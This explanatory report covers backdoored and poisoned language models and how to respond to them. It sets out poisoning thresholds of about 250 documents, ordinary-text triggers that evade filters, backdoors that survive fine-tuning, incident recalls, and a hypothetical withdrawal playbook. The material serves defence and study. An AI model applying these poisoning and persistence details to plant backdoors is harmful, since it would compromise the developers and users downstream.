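The method depends on a known relationship between the correct answers to different questions. Multiplication problems have such a relationship, but requests for summaries or computer programs usually do not, so the proof offers no general way to clean a language model.

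TrojAI teams tried to remove backdoors by training models further, cutting out parts of them and filtering out suspicious inputs. These methods reduced how often the backdoors worked, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot be certain a model is completely clean afterwards.

### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data. The experiments used models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, even though the largest had more than 20 times as much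 clean data as the smallest.

An attacker who had to control 0.1% of a collection of 100 million documents would need 100,000 documents. One person could plausibly publish 250 web pages, but probably not 100,000 without anybody noticing.

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the number might be different for much larger ones. In the experiments, the documents went straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

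Developers usually give a model further training before they release it, which might weaken a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether backdoors could survive further training on clean data that turns a model into an AI agent. Some did, and the attacks succeeded more often in larger models. Triggers made of ordinary text were the more dangerous kind, so filtering out strange-looking strings would not be enough.

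### Has anyone found a backdoored model in real use?

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. The TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. They wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild", but warned against treating this as a guarantee of safety.

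The public examples of backdoored weights come from research. Two of the models in Microsoft's test were on Hugging Face with "backdoor" in their names. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied the Gaperon models, whose triggers make them switch languages. The five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were real attacks, but they used chat templates and hidden programs, not backdoored weights.

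Nobody can calculate a typical detection delay until there is a confirmed case. The delay includes the time before anybody thinks to scan the model, so the hours a scan takes would underestimate it.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that there are no backdoored models. Suppose 20 have been on a hub for a year, and each had a 5% chance of being discovered in that time. The chance that nobody found any of them is:

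0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The real chance of discovery might be even lower. People often notice a malicious package because it slows a computer down or contacts an unfamiliar server. A backdoored model does nothing unusual until somebody uses the trigger, and even then a bad answer can look like an ordinary mistake. Hugging Face's documented scans would not reveal a backdoor in the weights either.

If researchers do find a case, they will have to decide when the detection delay began. Suppose an attacker posts poisoned web pages in January 2025, a developer copies them in June, and the resulting model comes out in January 2026. If somebody discovers the backdoor in July 2026, the delay is six months measured from the model's release, or 18 months measured from when the pages were posted.

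## Withdrawing a tampered model or dataset

When researchers confirm that a model is malicious, the hub can disable its repository as quickly as a registry can remove a package. The rest of the response is harder, especially if the problem is in the weights.

| Task | Malicious package | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new downloads | The registry removes the release. | The hub disables the repository. |
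| Find copies | Search for the name, version and hash. | The same search finds exact copies but misses altered ones. |
| Fix the product | Delete the malicious code and publish a new version. | Return to clean weights, retrain or fine-tune. |
| Deal with earlier harm | Replace any secrets the payload could reach. | Review what the model wrote or decided. |

A maintainer can delete the malicious lines from a package and leave the rest alone, but a backdoor in a model may depend on many of its weights, and those weights may also help the model do useful work.

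People also alter models more than they alter packages. They make quantized copies, fine-tune models (train them further on their own examples) and merge the weights of several models into one. Each resulting model has a different hash from the original but may still contain its backdoor.

### Copies on other services

One of the five malicious GGUF models of November 2026 was still available elsewhere after its Hugging Face repository was gone. On 29 November KIberblick found the same file on Ollama, a service for downloading and running models on personal computers. Its Ollama page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file without downloading it, because Ollama lists each file's hash and this one matched a hash that Düzgün had published. The model had a different name on Ollama, so a search for the Hugging Face names would have missed it.

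Disabling a repository leaves every downloaded copy in place. KIberblick advises organisations to search their servers, model caches and internal registries for the files by hash, since users may have renamed them. It also recommends taking an infected file out of use but keeping it until the security team decides whether it needs the file as evidence.

In these five models the malicious parts were separate from the weights, so the files could be repaired. Düzgün released a tool, gguf-radar, that rebuilds a clean file without changing the weights. It can remove a malicious chat template or a hidden program, but not a backdoor in the weights.

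Other people's copies can keep a model available long after the original is removed. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found that each original in one category of models had been repackaged 2.4 times on average, often by unrelated accounts.

A publisher who wants to withdraw a model should avoid deleting their account. According to Hive Security, once an account is deleted, anyone can register the old username on Hugging Face. An attacker could use it to publish a new model at an address that other people's programs still load models from. It is safer to keep the account and replace the model with a warning.

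### How LAION recalled a dataset

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses for more than 5.8 billion captioned pictures, which many developers used to train image generators. Its withdrawal shows how a recall works, although nobody had tampered with it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), which identified 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023), the nonprofit that compiled the list, took its datasets offline on 19 December.

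LAION (2024) says it heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION then urged everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or remove the suspect links, but it could not force them to.

LAION was able to clean up the dataset because in early 2023 it had computed a hash of every picture, in case someone later tampered with the dataset by replacing pictures. After the recall, child protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known illegal pictures and links. LAION compared these with its own hashes and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. Many of the links were probably dead by then.

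LAION published the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, 255 days after the withdrawal. Anyone who still had the old list could delete every entry that was not in the new one. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries, so comparing the two lists would not reveal which links led to illegal pictures.

A list of addresses is easy to repair because each entry is separate, but the models that developers had trained on the pictures were harder to repair. The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing them "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* describes how one of the best known, an older version of Stable Diffusion, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it eight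 months after the recall. Models trained on a dataset can remain available after it is withdrawn, so somebody has to trace them separately.

### Checking a hub after a break-in

Sometimes it is unclear whether anything needs to be withdrawn. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face had to find out whether the intruder had altered any of the models and datasets it hosts.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company uses a language model to help separate real warning signs from routine security alerts, and several related signs exposed the break-in. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the job because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran an openly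 available model on its own machines.

Hugging Face said it found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it said it had "verified clean". The statement did not explain how the company had checked the hosted files. A log of the intruder's actions could show whether any of them changed a public file, but only if the log was complete. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later published a 23-page account, and that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had been involved.

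Users could also check for themselves, as the customer who exposed the Codecov attack did. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash before July could compare it with the hash of the file on the site afterwards, but this works only for models whose hashes someone had recorded.

### Declared parents and AI inventories

To warn everyone affected by a backdoored model, responders need to find the models derived from it. The easiest place to look is the base_model field on Hugging Face, where publishers can name the model that theirs is derived from.

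*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants. Of the 18 derived directly from it, five were fine-tuned models and the rest were quantized copies. Some other families spanned nearly 40 generations. The true families are probably larger, because the trees include only relationships that publishers declared.

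Many publishers do not declare what their models were built from. Of the 1,922,385 Hugging Face models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 29.6% had a declared base model and 7.1% had a declared training dataset. Some models without a declared base model were not derived from another model, so the share of derived models missing this record must be lower than 70.4%. Hugging Face does not verify the base model field, so a malicious publisher could name a false parent.

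Missing records matter more in long families. Suppose 80% of publishers name the immediate parent and nobody names earlier ancestors. The chance of tracing a model back through four generations is:

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

More than half of the models at that distance would be missing from the family tree.

When a model's base_model field is empty, its written description can sometimes help identify the parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this by removing the field from 2,055 derived models with known parents. The correct parent was among the model names in the description in 54.3% of cases. Publishers who leave the field empty may write less informative descriptions, so the method would probably find a smaller share of undeclared parents.

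An organisation also needs to know which of its products contain the model. SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for listing the components of a piece of software, and both have begun to add fields for AI. A company that kept such lists for all its products could search them for a withdrawn model in minutes.

However, inventories generated from public information leave a lot out. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports an average completeness score of 54 out of 100 for CycloneDX inventories generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models, all with more than 100 downloads. Only 39% of the inventories listed a dataset, and 0.22% had a meaningful description. None of the fields in the paper's results names the parent model.

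Some of these gaps may come from the tool that produced the inventories. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 inventories, though at least some publishers had probably described one. A company can get better records by noting the source, version and hash of each model when it downloads it.

### Inferring descent from the weights

A model's weights can show which parent model it was fine-tuned from, even if the publisher doesn't say. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a descendant's weights still resemble its parent's, while the weights of two models trained separately do not resemble each other.

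*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that uses this resemblance. It reads weights from the same positions in two models and calculates how closely they match, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated models score about 0. A quantized copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. The tool combines this score with three other comparisons. It takes about two minutes per model because it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for all the weights.

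The same samples can show what went into a merged model, which is useful because, as *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out, merging makes other ways of reconstructing a family tree unreliable. Most merging methods take roughly a weighted average of the parents. Suppose two sampled weights are 1.0 and 3.0 in parent A, 2.0 and 1.0 in parent B, and 1.3 and 2.4 in the merged model. The merged model must be 70% A and 30% B, because:

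0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.3

0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 2.4

Using about half a million sampled weights per layer type, the tool recovered one merged model's published proportions to within 0.011. Responders could use such an estimate to learn that a backdoored parent makes up, for example, 30% of a merged model, but not whether the backdoor still works.

In a test, the tool identified the parents of all 13 derived models and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with models that were not the parent. But a tool that missed one parent in ten would still identify all 13 about a quarter of the time (0.9^13 ≈ 0.25).

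Bin Adil and Aamir designed the tool to avoid false accusations, so it gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. Responders to a backdoor would probably rather test a few unrelated models than miss an infected one, which would do more harm. They could lower the threshold and check the extra matches by hand.

The tool also could not determine which of two versions of Mistral 7B was the parent of one fine-tuned model, because the model closely matched both. If an attacker had tampered with only one version, responders would have to test the descendants of both. The method cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers without copying its weights. A determined attacker may also be able to disguise copied weights.

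At two minutes per model, one computer would need more than 11 years to search a hub of three million models. Responders could first rule out most of them by the number of layers, which is in the small header at the start of each file. A hub could also sample each model once, at upload, and keep the results for later searches.

### Three ways to repair a model

The quickest repair is for the developer to republish the weights of an earlier version, so that users lose only the later improvements. This requires a clean earlier version, which may not exist. If the backdoor came from poisoned data, every version trained on those data is suspect.

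Retraining from scratch removes the old weights, but the backdoor may return if the poisoned data are still in the dataset. These data are hard to find because about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Most people who build on someone else's large model also can't afford to retrain it.

Fine-tuning is much cheaper, and the owners of many descendants will have done it already without knowing about the backdoor. Unfortunately, it often leaves the backdoor working. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model to sort news articles by topic, and the backdoor still succeeded about 40% of the time. An attacker who can try five times would then succeed at least once in 92% of cases, if the attempts are independent:

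1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92

The model sorted articles almost exactly as well as one without a backdoor (91.55% correct compared with 91.68%), so its owner would have had no reason to be suspicious.

In other experiments, how well a backdoor survived fine-tuning depended on its design. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that several rounds of fine-tuning made existing backdoors 50% to 70% less effective. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested models that control robots. After fine-tuning on clean data, an older kind of backdoor worked 32% to 39% of the time, while one designed to survive fine-tuning worked 80% to 95%.

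How well a backdoor works after further training also depends on its trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* measured how often an attack on one 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in 32 attempts after each stage of further training before release. With an ordinary-text trigger, the figure was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. With a strange-looking trigger, it was 13.1% and 10.5%. The 92% is not comparable with the 40% in *MetaBackdoor*, because a backdoor that works on only 8% of attempts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time.

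None of this training targeted the backdoor. A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to behave normally when the trigger appears, which should work better. But the model might still respond to a similar phrase or have a second, undiscovered backdoor. Returning to clean weights is therefore safer, and fine-tuning is best used as a temporary measure for a model that people cannot stop using.

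### From first report to recovery

Suppose a company publishes a popular base model called Fern. Version 1.0 is clean, but version 1.1, published in March, has a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. A researcher discovers the backdoor in September. By then, Fern 1.1 has 1,000 public models derived from it, though nobody knows the number.

1. **Report.** The researcher uses the security contacts of the company and the hub to send both of them the trigger and some example prompts. The weak point is the choice of contact. If the message goes to an inbox that nobody reads, the company may first hear of the problem from a journalist, as LAION did.

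2. **Confirmation.** The company gives both versions 100 programming tasks, with and without the trigger, and checks the code with a program that finds security flaws. With the trigger, version 1.1 writes insecure code in 94 tasks and version 1.0 in two, about the same as without it. This confirms the backdoor in 1.1. It does not prove that 1.0 is clean, because 1.0 could have a different trigger.

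3. **Withdrawal.** The hub disables version 1.1 and leaves a warning on its page. It sends the file hashes to other services that host models, which have to remove their own copies. Hashes will not find the quantized copies, and nobody can remove the files that people have already downloaded.

4. **Warning.** The company publishes an advisory with the affected version, dates and hashes. It has to decide whether to include the trigger. Owners of descendants need the trigger to test their models, but attackers could use it against any model still running. The company could first give it privately to the hubs and the largest users, then publish it a few days later. The risk is that somebody leaks it in the meantime.

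5. **Tracing.** The hub searches for descendants. The base_model field identifies 500, written descriptions another 150, and comparisons of weights another 200. The remaining 150 have changed too much or are on other services. The search also turns up descendants of version 1.0, because the two versions' weights are so similar.

6. **Testing.** The owner of each descendant tests it with the trigger. Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor, so a few prompts are not enough. If it now works 5% of the time, ten prompts would miss it in 60% of cases (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), but 100 prompts would miss it in less than 1% (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). Many owners will have abandoned their models and will never run the test, so the hub may have to do it for them.

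7. **Repair.** The company publishes the weights of version 1.0 again as version 1.2, so that anyone who asks for the newest version gets clean weights. It also investigates how the backdoor got in, since the same poisoned data or stolen account could affect version 1.3. People who made quantized copies can convert the clean weights in the same way. People who fine-tuned version 1.1 have to repeat the work, which they can do only if they kept their training examples and settings.

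8. **Recovery.** Companies that used Fern search their inventories and model caches for version 1.1 and any affected descendants, then replace them. They also have to review code that the model wrote between March and September. A program that finds security flaws can help, but only if the company knows which code came from Fern. Replacing the model does not fix insecure code that is already in a product.
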